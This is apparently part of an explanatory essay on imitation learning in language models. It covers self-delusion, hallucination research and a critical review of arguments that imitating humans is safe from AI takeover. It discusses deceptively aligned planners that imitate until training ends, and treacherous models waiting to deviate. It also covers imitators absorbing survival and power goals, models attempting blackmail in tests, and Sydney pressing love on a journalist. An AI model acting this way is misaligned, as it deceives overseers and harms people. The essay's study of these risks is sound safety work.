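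Three runs of each kind are only an illustration, but the probabilities explain why the imitator gets stuck. When the expert picks a machine, the odds that it is the best one rather than any particular other rise sixfold (0.6 against 0.1). When a machine fails to pay, those odds fall to a third of what they were (0.25 against 0.75). An imitator that counts its own choice as evidence applies both factors, so each time it plays a machine and loses, it doubles the odds that the machine is the best. If it treated its choice as an intervention, it would apply only the second factor, and the same loss would cut the odds to a third of what they were.

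In language, $\theta$ can be anything the writer knew, intended or felt that the text does not show. Ortega and colleagues conclude that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions". They add that a more powerful model or more data would not remove the bias. Even a data set with every possible sequence of actions and observations would not remove it, because the people in the records knew $\theta$ when they acted. Every refusal in the lender's archive was written by someone who knew the applicant's debts, so the archive has no example of what should follow a refusal written without that knowledge.

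### Tests on small models

Douglas and colleagues tested these claims on small networks. They start with a stock trader who has private information, and who buys when a share is about to rise and sells when it is about to fall. A model that sees only the trades and their results learns that every trade makes a profit. When it trades by itself, it still predicts a profit every time, although half of its trades lose money.

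For the experiment, Douglas and colleagues replaced the trader with a padlock of 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the other five changed from game to game. In the training data, experts who knew the full code set every switch correctly. The model could therefore learn ten of the settings, but for the other five it learned only that whatever an expert does is right. They measured the model's delusion as the gap between its probability that the lock was open and the true probability. They then trained it further on its own attempts, with the failures marked as failures.

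| Padlock model | Delusion | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert games | 1.39 | 16.3% |
| Then trained on its own games | 0.18 | 17.1% |
| Trained on random games only | not given | 0.05% |

The further training cut the delusion to about an eighth, so the model largely stopped predicting that the lock was open when it wasn't. The success rate hardly changed, because the model couldn't learn a code that changed every time.

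A second fault they describe, predictor-policy incoherence, concerns the imitator's future actions rather than its past ones. They introduce it with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Choosing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best play. Opening with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player chooses next, and all other sequences lose.

Now suppose the training data come from players who choose at random. One in eight plays three diamonds and wins, and one in four opens with a heart and wins. So only a third of the winners opened with a diamond, and a model that imitates winners will do so a third of the time, even though it would win every game it opened that way. In the data, an opening diamond was usually followed by a mistake, and the model chooses its first card as if it would make the same mistakes.

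This model wins two thirds of its games, compared with three eighths for the random players. Half of its winning games open with a diamond, because it now always wins after that opening. If it trains on those winning games, its odds of opening with a diamond double. They double again with each further round, and the model approaches perfect play. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining leads to the best policy in general, as long as the original data include every action in every situation.

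They tested their theory on noughts and crosses with a Decision Transformer, a network that learns from recorded games and their results, then plays when prompted with a winning result. They trained it on all 255,168 possible games and had it play against random opponents, scoring a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. When it moved first, its average score was 0.71, which rose to 0.83 after two rounds of training on its own games. The improvement fits their theory, but practice against the same weak opponents might also have raised the score for other reasons. Their direct measure of incoherence did not fall steadily (4.48, then 4.05, then 4.63), though they had predicted only that it must fall in the long run.

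Douglas and colleagues argue that a larger model or more of the same data can't fix either fault, because neither comes from poor prediction. In the card game, the model's estimate of how winners open is exactly right. This is the main reason to doubt that scale alone will make a model that predicts people well also act well in their place. The argument depends on the data staying the same, though. A larger model might get more out of the observations it has, and a larger collection of text usually includes new kinds of writer. Douglas and colleagues did not test a full-scale language model, which they name as the next step.

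### Invented facts

Language models often state plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations. Douglas and colleagues suggest how self-delusion might contribute. For example, a user asks who wrote a research paper, and the model, being unsure, guesses "Maxwell". The guess becomes part of the text the model must continue. People who name an author in writing usually know who it was, so the model continues as if Maxwell had written the paper.

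*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) considers a guessing game in which a language model is supposed to think of a number, answer a user's questions about it, and finally say which number it chose. The paper proposes replaying the game with randomness in the model's choice of words only when it gives that final answer. All the replays are identical up to the last question, so if the answers differ, the model had not settled on those different numbers beforehand. Even if it strongly favours one number when asked, that doesn't show it chose the number earlier. Human players report a number they have already picked, but the model makes the report without having picked one, just as the lender's imitator writes that debts are too high without having seen any.

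Self-delusion can explain why a model sticks to a guess, but not why it guessed. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the guessing to pretraining. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not come across someone's birthday can't work it out. Kalai and colleagues start from the point that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. They show that a pretrained model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the rate at which it would misjudge statements as true or false. For facts without a pattern, this leads to a bound based on the singleton rate $\text{sr}$, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data:

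$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples and $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, $\delta$, is the model's miscalibration, or how far its total probability for the statements it favours differs from their true frequency. Suppose a fifth of the examples are singletons and $\delta$ is zero. With a billion examples, at least 19% of the model's statements about birthdays will be false, even if the training data contain no errors. With a million, the lower bound falls to about 8%.

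The singleton rate matters because, by an estimate Alan Turing devised, the share of facts that appear only once in a sample indicates how many more the sample has missed. If many birthdays in the data each come from a single obituary, many other people's obituaries must be missing from the data. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved an earlier version of the result without prompts or "I don't know" answers. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) points out that calibration is normally a virtue, but on rare facts it can force a model to give probability to statements that are not in the data and may be false.

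Kalai and colleagues treat this as a statistical problem and don't discuss reasons, but their birthday example has the same structure as the lender's archive. The person who wrote the obituary knew the date, but the model has learned only that such texts contain dates. If it states birthdays as often and as confidently as people do, it will make some up.

However, the bound applies only to well-calibrated pretrained models. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that answered from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent anything. They think invented facts persist in finished products because of how models are graded. In nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, "I don't know" earns no points, so a guess can only help. They propose penalizing mistakes, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident and deducting nine points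 for each wrong answer. So when a chatbot makes up a birthday today, the cause may be its later training more than what it learned by imitation.

Fine-tuning may add another cause, according to an explanation by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, reported in The Decoder. Suppose the fine-tuning examples include a question about the spin-off film on Han Solo, with the correct answer, "Solo". If the model did not learn this fact in pretraining, the example teaches it to give an answer when it doesn't know one. The person who wrote the example knew the answer, but the model sees only a question and a confident reply. The essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, on the AI Alignment Forum, likewise attributes the problem to the possibility that the human demonstrator knows more than the model.

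Two experiments fit this account. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples slowly, and its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as it learned them. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that a model's made-up answers resemble the answers in the fine-tuning examples that went beyond its knowledge. If so, developers could teach the model to admit ignorance by changing the answers in those examples to "I don't know".

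Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) point to another mechanism in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They fine-tuned a small model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not. Its accuracy on other facts it already knew reached 93%, then dropped by about 15 points as it learned the new ones. When they left out the new facts, its accuracy stayed high.

To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues invented up to a million places and assigned each to a country. In one version the names resembled those of real cities, such as "Bergadena", and in another they were random codes. Both versions train a model to state things it had no way of knowing, so if the harm came from a habit of answering without knowledge, both should do similar damage. With a million facts, training on the realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on what it had known before by 39 points, while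 training on the codes lowered it by at most four. They conclude that new facts mainly overwrite old ones with similar names. With 10,000 invented places, the damage rose step by step from 2.1 points to 10.3 as the names became more like real ones. When they penalised the model for moving away from its earlier outputs during fine-tuning, the loss in the first experiment shrank from 15 points to about two.

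This weakens the earlier evidence from fine-tuning, since forgetting can produce the same rise in errors. But Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model used to get that question right. Their figures would therefore not show a habit of bluffing on questions whose answers the model never knew, which are the questions Schulman's explanation is about. On those questions, Kang and colleagues' result still supports imitation as a cause.

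### Causal parrots

The lender's imitator writes about debts as a cause without having access to any debts. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that language models handle causes in general this way. A person can learn that altitude affects temperature by taking measurements in many places and inferring which causes the other, or by reading it on Wikipedia. A language model learns it by reading, and on their view it repeats causal knowledge that people worked out.

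Zečević and colleagues present this as a way around a theorem associated with Judea Pearl, which holds that observations alone don't determine what an intervention would do unless one adds causal assumptions. Text often states such assumptions in words, so a model could learn about causes from it, even though the theorem by itself suggests otherwise. They conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because the fact was in its training data and repeating it lowered the loss. They admit that they can't prove this, because they would have to trace where the causal statements in the training data came from and show that those statements were the answers that gave the lowest loss.

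If this argument is right, a model could state human reasons correctly without acting on them. It might write that lenders refuse people because of debt, since it has read this many times, while basing its own refusals on the form.

Their tests of four models gave mixed results. Some questions were about chains of causes, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. Others were about everyday physics, or repeated the causal chains with words instead of letters.

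| | Chains with letters | Everyday physics | Chains with words |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 20% | 19% | 27% |
| Luminous | 50% | 11% | 47% |
| GPT-3 | 45% | 61% | 33% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 92% | 87% |

On the chains with letters, the three older models did worse than always answering "yes", which would have scored 75%. Zečević and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had seen the letter and physics questions in training, because they had published an earlier version of the paper. They raise no such doubt about the chains with words. Six of those questions used invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong", so GPT-4 can't have read what Quabs cause, yet it answered all six correctly. A defender of the thesis could reply that it had read the general rule for chains, which textbooks often state. But a model that applies a rule to things it has never read about is doing more than reciting a fact, so the parrot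 comparison fits it less well.

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) raises the broader objection that a model's training data can include the results of experiments, as in the mechanic's forum post about the dashboard light. In the paper's tests, agents trained only to imitate an expert who ran experiments learned to experiment themselves, and did so correctly on causal structures they had not met before. When the training data included explanations, such agents could generalise almost perfectly even if cause and correlate had always occurred together in that data.

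The second result applies to the lender. If the clerk attaches the form to every refusal and no approval, the decisions alone can't show whether debt or the form matters. But the letters give debt as the reason and never mention the form, so tracking debt helps a model that has to predict the explanations as well as the decisions. The model might still base its decisions on the form and use debt only in its explanations. The explanations would also mislead it if the lender's stated reason weren't the real one.

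### When the errors disappear

As with the hospital notes, variety helps if some of the new data separate the cause from its correlate. Suppose a second lender also refuses people with high debts, but attaches the form to half of its refusals and half of its approvals. The form rule is wrong for 500 of this lender's 1,000 letters, which raises the number of letters that contradict it across both archives from 20 to 520. If we instead added a thousand lenders with the first lender's habits, only one letter in fifty would contradict the rule, the same proportion as before.

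Self-delusion disappears if the imitator can see everything the demonstrator relied on. Ortega and colleagues point out that it then makes no difference whether the imitator treats its past actions as evidence. If the file included applicants' debts, the lender's imitator would refuse the right people and give them the true reason. Partial information also helps. If the applications let the model judge correctly in nine cases out of ten whether debts are high, and it refuses each applicant with the probability that their debts are high, about 90 applicants in 1,000 receive a false explanation instead of 250. For this reason, Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to be negligible in many practical settings. It should matter most where people act on things they seldom write down, which often include their motives.

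If the cause has to stay hidden, the model can learn from what happens when it acts. In one method from Ortega and colleagues, the model acts, the expert says what he would have done at that point, and training makes the expert's answer more probable. The expert must know the hidden fact, so the lender would have to look up the debts of every applicant the model dealt with. The retraining that Douglas and colleagues propose uses a record of outcomes instead of an expert. The lender's model would send its letters, learn which refusals were mistaken, and stop treating its own refusals as proof of debt, but like the padlock model, it still could not identify which applicants to refuse.

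The record of outcomes is essential. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text goes back into the training data as if a person had written it, training on that text will only confirm the model's own delusions. For example, if a chatbot credits Maxwell as the author on a web page, that page then counts as further evidence that he was the author.

A human clerk without access to the register would ask applicants about their debts. The lender's archive contains no examples of this, because the lender never had to ask. A model also trained on letters from lenders who do have to ask might learn to do so. But it would have to detect that it, like those lenders, has no register, and each confident refusal it writes makes its text look more like the work of a lender who has one.

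## The case that imitating humans is a safe route to advanced AI

The lender's imitator refuses loans to people who should get them and gives them false reasons, but careless human lenders do the same kind of harm. Defenders of imitation are mostly concerned with the much larger danger that an AI system takes control of the world and humanity dies out. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that a system trained to imitate people would very probably not do this, however advanced it was.

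### The simple argument

No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell apart from a human. Training by imitation pushes a system towards being indistinguishable from humans, and a more advanced system should get closer. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who expects an imitator to cause extinction needs to explain carefully how the training would go so badly wrong.

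Their claim covers only extinction, not fraud or bad advice, and only systems that do nothing but imitate. They consider reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term dangerous, because training makes those agents as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible, and they want regulators to treat the two kinds of system differently. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that today's leading language models combine imitation with reinforcement learning.

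For imitation to be a route to advanced AI, the imitators would have to be useful as well as safe. Cohen (2019), in *Just Imitate Humans?*, suggested using them to stop anyone from building dangerous AI. Researchers would put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them images, videos and audio, and record what they typed. A program would learn to type what the group would have typed. The researchers would then run many copies of it, at much faster than human speed, to write code, earn money and monitor other people's computers. Cohen was fairly sure that seven billion copies, one to watch each person, would be enough. He thought that a thousand might be enough, or even ten if they could earn the money to pay for more.

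He admitted that a dictator would love to have so much surveillance and control. One commenter objected that an imitator has to model people in detail, while a reinforcement learning agent could become dangerous without this, so a reckless team might finish one first. Cohen replied that an agent would also need a good model of human strategy to take over the world. Another commenter pointed out that the copies would have to make plans that involve copying themselves and thinking faster, which nobody in the house had ever done.

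### Whether the data favour a dangerous explanation

Cohen and Hutter reconstruct six arguments against their view, most of them from blog posts and online comments. Three concern the explanation an imitator might find for the human behaviour in its data.

Paul Christiano's Cartesian Demon Argument (2016) concerns a predictor that gives more weight to simpler explanations of its data. One possible explanation is that intelligent beings in another world are broadcasting the data, hoping that a predictor somewhere will come to rely on them. They would reproduce human behaviour faithfully until an important moment, then insert a "mistake" that served their own ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that these beings would have to pick our world by luck from all the worlds worth exploiting. An explanation in which the data come from a random world worth exploiting needs the same luck but not the beings,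 so it is simpler. They add that if the explanation with the beings were simpler, we should suspect that they are behind everything we have ever seen. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on comparing the lengths of programs that nobody has written. Christiano claimed only that his argument might be right.

The Character Destiny Argument comes from a 2022 story by the writer Gwern Branwen. In this scenario, a text imitator deludes itself into treating its own recent output as the beginning of a story about a superintelligent AI, and it continues the story until the AI takes over. Cohen and Hutter reply that this is unlikely unless someone deliberately starts such a story. Even then, they argue, the imitator would write what a human author would write, and no human author knows how to take over the real world, so the story would not cause a takeover even if the imitator's output were connected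 to the internet.

That limit on the author's knowledge is the strong part of the reply. The claim that someone would have to start the story deliberately is weaker, because developers routinely tell chatbots that they are AI systems. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) attributes the blackmail that some models attempt in tests to characters drawn from fiction about AI. Hubinger expects more capable models to get better at acting out a guess about how a real superintelligence would behave. He is writing about models trained with reinforcement learning, but the point also applies to pure imitators. If an imitator predicts what a real superintelligence would write, instead of what a novelist would write, its output is no longer limited by what novelists know.

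### A planner without the human limits

David Krueger's argument, which Cohen and Hutter call the Simplicity of Optimality Argument, is the most relevant to what an imitator learns. In their version, "achieve this goal in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve it as a human would", so an imitator may model some of the human actions in its data as the best possible ones. In similar situations, it would then do what is best for the goal instead of what a human would do, and the best way to achieve almost any goal includes taking control of humanity first.

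Cohen and Hutter answer that nobody has ever acted optimally in this sense. A person might spend hours on the wording of a paper, but an optimal planner would first secure the world's resources to make sure the wording was right. They also point out that a predictor has to explain all of its data, and that the hypothesis that people always act like people is simpler than the hypothesis that they do so except in a few special situations, where they act optimally.

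These are good answers to the argument as they state it, but *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) makes a different one. Krueger assumes that an imitator will learn roughly the process behind human decisions, and that this process includes planning. But the imitator probably won't learn it exactly. A person might plan only so far ahead, or value gains only up to some limit, and the imitator might learn the planning without the limit. Krueger doesn't say that any human action looks optimal. The claim that superhuman planning is simpler comes from his later comment on *Just Imitate Humans?*.

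So Krueger's imitator has learned something true about how people decide, and the danger comes from a detail it got wrong. For example, suppose a clerk never plans more than 20 steps ahead, every task in the recordings takes at most 10 steps, and nothing the clerk does in one task affects the next. A model that plans 20 steps ahead and one that plans without limit then predict the same actions. The unlimited model is slightly simpler because it leaves out the number 20. The two can differ once someone gives them a task longer than 20 steps.

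Cohen replied in the same discussion that the data would immediately rule out dangerous planners, because someone who planned without limit would be trying to take over the world, and the people in the recordings are not. In the clerk's case, real recordings would not meet the condition that one task never affects the next. A clerk who planned without limit would spend her afternoons gaining money and influence, but the recordings show her filing. The reply works well against a planner with no limit, provided the recordings include chances to gain power that people passed up. It is less effective against a planner that looks only somewhat further ahead than people do.

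Krueger called this a very good argument but was not sure that it settled the matter. He pictured a neural network that learns in jumps and might learn to plan in general before it learned how people restrict their planning, which would leave a dangerous period in between. Another commenter worried that further training would be more likely to make such a network better at working out what a human would do than to make its values more human.

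In response to a similar worry, Cohen and Hutter argue that training scores explanations by how well they fit the data, so if a small change would improve the fit, an advanced system will probably make it. This is convincing for mistakes that affect predictions on the training data. But training creates no pressure to correct a mistake that doesn't affect those predictions, just as more hours of driving would not correct the rule about the brake light. Krueger's dangerous period, on the other hand, matters only if a half-trained network can affect the world, which developers can largely prevent. He also granted that small errors might be harmless and described himself as quite uncertain about how much the problem matters.

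### Whether a planner inside the imitator could take over

The other three arguments suppose that some part of the imitator pursues a goal of its own.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's Attention Director Argument (2008) holds that good prediction requires choosing what to think about. The part of the system that makes these choices has accurate prediction as its goal, which, like almost any goal, is easier to reach with the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would need a model of what its choices affect. In the simple model, they affect only the current computation, which ends when the prediction comes out. In the more complicated model, they also affect a physical computer and, through it, the rest of the world. The simple model explains everything that has happened so far, so nothing in training favors the complicated one.

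One could object that an imitator must understand the world to predict people, and that the world includes the computer it runs on. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planner also needs to know what would happen if it made choices that it doesn't in fact make. An accurate description of the world doesn't include this, so a planner would have to learn it separately. They don't estimate how much more learning this requires. It may be little for a model that has read thousands of pages about computers and neural networks.

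In the Rational Subroutine Argument (2023), Yudkowsky holds that a system that can imitate people reasoning from ends to means must itself be able to reason this way. Cohen and Hutter accept that but deny that it is dangerous. They argue that people reason from ends to means rather lazily, and that an imitator only needs to do the same. They also point out that a planning procedure takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a description of what those actions do, and returns a plan. It could work out which emails and bank transfers would get a computer factory built, but the factory would not be built unless something sent the emails and made the transfers.

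This reply separates being able to plan from acting on a plan, and it defeats the short form of the argument. It offers less protection once someone connects the imitator's output to a real email account, because the imitator then sends the emails it predicts the person would send, which carries out the plan it attributes to them. If that attribution is right, the result is an ordinary human plan, and the simple argument applies. If the imitator is wrong about the person's goal, or has missed a limit on how far they would go, the emails will serve the mistaken plan.

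The Deceptive Alignment Argument is about a system that behaves well during training for the wrong reason. Cohen and Hutter adapt it from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, whose examples involved reinforcement learning. The argument compares two networks. One works out what a human would do and outputs that. The other contains a planner that has its own goal and has worked out that training will alter it unless its outputs match the human's. The planner therefore imitates the human until training ends and then pursues its goal. Both networks have the same loss, so the training data doesn't distinguish them, just as the driver's recordings don't distinguish the two braking rules.

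Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to expect the honest network. First, the planner would need to believe that it lives in a world that continues after the current computation and that it remains the same thing from one computation to the next, but predicting people requires neither belief. Second, the planner does no useful work. The second network must also contain a part that works out what the human would do, and during training the planner only approves that part's output. Training should therefore put the planner's parameters to better use, or at least let them decay, just as a network trained to recognise both pictures and music loses its ability to recognise music if its training continues with only pictures.

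The point about useless work is the stronger of the two, but it is incomplete. If the planner always approves, replacing it with a constant "yes" doesn't change the loss, so the loss alone doesn't favor removing the planner. Whether training removes it depends on competition for parameters or a preference for simpler networks, and the strength of both depends on the network's design. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the argument isn't conclusive and that some designs complicate it, such as those in which the planner shares parameters with the part that imitates.

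Hubinger has since moved some way towards their view of pure imitation. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he says that a purely predictive loss should produce "a predictor, not an agent", and that this has stayed true as models have grown. He now puts the chance that pretraining alone leads to catastrophic misalignment at 1–5%, down from 5–10% in early 2024. These are personal estimates, but he was lead author on the paper behind the argument. He thinks the greatest danger is reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks.

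### An imitator that asks

The simple argument assumes that the imitator will imitate well. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that asks the demonstrator for help when it can't tell what the demonstrator would do. Training and use are not separate phases, because the demonstrator stays available and the imitator keeps learning from the answers. Earlier theory covered only tasks that start afresh after a failure, but this paper covers a setting that never restarts.

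The imitator begins with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a weight that reflects how plausible it is. It updates these weights only on actions that the demonstrator chose, so it never treats its own actions as evidence about the demonstrator. At each step, it considers the most plausible models, meaning those whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of all models at least as plausible, including itself. For each action $a$, it uses the lowest probability that any of these top models gives. The probabilities that remain may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall $\theta$ is the probability that it asks:

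$$p(a) = \min_{\pi' \in \text{top}} \pi'(a), \qquad \theta = 1 - \sum_{a} p(a)$$

In the example of the lender whose clerk attached a form to every refusal and to no approval, the imitator has two equally plausible models. One refuses because of debt and the other because of the form. If each gives 99% to the decision its rule implies, both give refusal 99% and approval 1% for a file with high debts and a form. The lowest values add up to 1, so the imitator acts without asking. For a file with low debts and a form, the lowest value is 1% for either decision, so the imitator asks with a probability of 98%. Each time the lender approves such a file, the odds of the debt rule rise by a factor of 99. If $\alpha$ is one in a million, the imitator drops the form rule after four approvals. When the new regulation puts a form in every file, the lender therefore has to answer a few questions instead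 of facing 500 wrong refusals.

The safety of this design follows from taking the lowest probability. Let $\pi^d$ be the true demonstrator. As long as the top models include the true one, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. If it asks, the demonstrator chooses. The total probability of an action at any step is therefore at most:

$$p(a) + \theta\,\pi^d(a) \;\le\; (1 + \theta)\,\pi^d(a)$$

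If the demonstrator would take an action one time in a million, the imitator's chance of taking it is at most two in a million. If the demonstrator would never take it, neither will the imitator. Small increases can still build up over time. If $\theta$ were 0.1 at each of 100 steps, the probability of a particular chain of events could grow by a factor of up to about 14,000. Cohen and colleagues also prove that $\theta$ shrinks over time, which matters because of this buildup.

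A test of the design simulated a travel agency, where an employee recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. There were 531,441 possible models of the employee. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator consulted the employee an average of about 487 times per run, or for about 4% of the recommendations it had to make. No client left, although some would have left after a single restaurant without a Michelin star.

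The proven bounds are far weaker than this. The main theorem limits the probability of an event when the imitator acts, provided the event is unlikely enough when the demonstrator acts. With only two possible demonstrators, equally likely at the start, two actions, a single step and an $\alpha$ of 0.01, that limit falls below 1 only for events that the demonstrator would cause with probability below about $10^{-214}$. The theorem shows that a guarantee of this kind is possible, but its bounds are too weak to give practical assurance of safety.

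The guarantee also requires the list to contain the true demonstrator, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. Someone must set $\alpha$ well below the true model's initial weight, which nobody knows. Finally, they assume "fairness", meaning that an action has the same effects whether the imitator or the demonstrator chooses it.

Fairness fails in the version of the lender's case where debts appear only in a separate register. The models soon all treat refusals as random, so the imitator doesn't ask. The lender refuses only people with high debts, while the imitator refuses people regardless of debt, so the same letter has different consequences depending on who sent it. Asking when models disagree can correct an imitator that has mistaken the form for the reason, but it doesn't help one that lacks the facts the reason depends on.

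Christiano and Cohen also disagreed about how often the imitator would have to ask the demonstrator, in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post in which Cohen announced the result. Christiano's example has a thousand models of the demonstrator, of which one is right, and a thousand decisions. At each decision, a different wrong model disagrees with the right one, so the imitator may have to ask every time. Any realistic list of models would be vastly longer. Cohen thought this pattern unlikely, because most wrong models would fail early and in large numbers. If each question halves the number of models, twenty questions are enough to narrow a million down to about one.

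The models that would not fail early are those that imitate faithfully and wait for a good moment to deviate. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy sketched a method for predictable demonstrators in which the number of questions depends mainly on the total weight of such treacherous models relative to the true one. Cohen expected the true model to be simpler than any treacherous one, since a treacherous model must both predict what the human would do and decide when to deviate. Christiano replied that a short program can sometimes find and run a longer one, so the treacherous model might still be simpler overall. He put a significant probability on treacherous models outweighing the true one by a factor of $2^{100}$ or more, which would make the method useless. He also doubted that neural networks could efficiently maintain many models at once, because training tends to settle on one.

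### Where the argument depends on human reasons

Cohen and Hutter's argument depends mainly on the premise that "an advanced imitation learner will likely imitate humans well". The evidence for this premise comes from situations like those in the training data. But *Just Imitate Humans?* proposes a system that may run as thousands of fast copies with more power than any person has had, and the argument holds only if the premise is true of that system too.

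Nobody in the data takes control of humanity. People may hold back because they care about others and have no wish to rule them, or because they can't succeed. Both explanations fit the data, since nobody has ever had the ability. An imitator that has learned to care about others, and to give this the weight that people give it, has a reason not to take control even when it gains the ability. If it has learned only that people don't attempt what they can't achieve, it loses its reason to hold back once it can succeed. A shallow rule such as "nobody ever takes control of humanity" could also turn out to be safe, but the data don't favour it over "nobody takes control without a good chance of success". The safety argument therefore needs an imitator that either has adopted the reasons people act on or asks for guidance when it hasn't.

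An AI that has taken over human reasons may still not be safe. Grilo (2024) posted a draft of Cohen and Hutter's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, and a reader there objected that people have failed to take control of humanity because they were unable to, not because they were unwilling. Nobody knows what people would do if they suddenly had that much power, and some would surely use it to rule everyone else. A perfect imitation of such a person would do the same. If one person in a hundred would seize control, a thousand imitators of randomly chosen people would include about ten that would. The reader agreed that imitators are probably safe, but only because he expected them to be too weak to take over, and he didn't think it wise to rely on that weakness in the long run.

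One reply is that the other half of the simple argument still holds, since even a tyrant would rarely choose extinction, which would kill the tyrant's own family and leave nobody to rule. This supports the paper's conclusion about extinction but does not rule out tyranny. Another reply is that people usually gain power gradually and lose interest in risky gains once they are comfortable, so a good imitator would too. That may be true of most people, but a few exceptions would be enough to cause a disaster. In the 2019 discussion, Cohen proposed imitating well-adjusted people, and he did not think their imitators would kill everyone, however strange the imitators' circumstances became.

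Asking for help gives an imitator a further defence. The predictions of its models of the demonstrator should differ most in situations unlike any in the data, so it would tend to ask just when it was about to gain unprecedented power. But asking would be slow, since a copy running a thousand times faster than a person would wait nearly 17 hours of its own time for an answer that took one minute. Christiano also questioned whether waiting is always safe, since many imitators might stop to ask at once. And the person answering would now hold the same unprecedented power. The theorem limits only behaviour that would have been unlikely from the demonstrator, so it does not rule out the imitator abusing the power if that person would.

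## The case that imitating humans is unsafe whether it succeeds or fails

Giving a machine an ordinary person's goals may be dangerous even if that person would never abuse power. People want things for themselves, such as staying alive, and some critics of imitation fear that a faithful copy would too. Others think an imitator learns to predict people without sharing their motives, so nobody can count on human kindness to restrain it. Paul Christiano's more mundane objection concerns an imitator that can't do everything the person can.

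### Wanting coffee

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, treats every word a person writes as a decision guided by larger goals. A journalist writes to hold the reader's attention and keep her job, a candidate to win office, and a suitor to get someone to marry him. Russell expects a model that imitates these decisions to pick up the goals as separate "modes" of writing, just as a model trained on many languages learns a mode for each. When something in a conversation activates a mode, the model chooses its words to achieve that mode's goal. The modes need not be consistent, so the same model might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

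Russell's example is a conversation between the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose and "Sydney", a pre-release version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Sydney wrote for pages that it loved Roose and that he did not love his wife. Roose tried to change the subject to garden rakes and programming languages, but Sydney kept returning to love. The transcript fits Russell's account, but it also fits a model that was continuing a love story and had no goal of its own, since a fictional suitor, like a real one, changes his approach when it fails.

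In a 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell argued more generally that if the system that produced the data was pursuing goals, the simplest way to reproduce its behaviour is probably to have something like those goals. This is close to the argument from hidden states, but here it serves as a warning that if good prediction requires a model to recover people's reasons, the model will recover the selfish ones too.

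In another talk, *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023), Russell explained that whether this is harmful depends on the kind of goal. Some goals, such as limiting climate change, are "common", meaning that everyone is happy no matter who achieves them. Others are "indexical", meaning that they refer to the individual who has them. For example, Russell wants to drink coffee himself, so a robot drinking it would not achieve his goal.

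Suppose a robot watches Russell make and drink coffee every morning. It could learn the goal "Russell has coffee" or the goal "whoever is acting has coffee". Its observations fit both because the person acting is always Russell, just as the brake light always came on when the driver braked. When the robot acts, the first goal leads it to bring Russell a cup, and the second leads it to get coffee for itself. Copying Russell's behaviour gives it the second goal, which is indexical, meaning that it refers to whoever holds it. A robot that gets itself coffee is only a nuisance, but Russell's other example of an indexical goal is becoming ruler of the universe, which would be dangerous for a robot to pursue.

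Russell therefore told the Senate that a model may pursue human goals "on behalf of humans, but not on its own behalf". He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, infer it from their behaviour, and help them get it. In an example from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, such a robot learns from a person's morning routine that coffee matters to them, then makes it without being asked. Russell argues that a machine like this has an incentive to let people switch it off, because it can learn something about what they want from that decision. In his 2024 talk, he said the approach was still some distance from replacing chatbots.

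Bengio and colleagues worry most in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) about goals such as survival and power, which help with almost any other goal. People pursue these goals, so a model trained on human writing should absorb them. The context determines whom the model imitates, and a long context can pick out a very specific kind of person, who may not be benevolent. The model may infer a goal this person would have and write text that serves it, even if the prompt never mentions that goal. Developers try to evoke well-behaved personas, but they can't anticipate every context.

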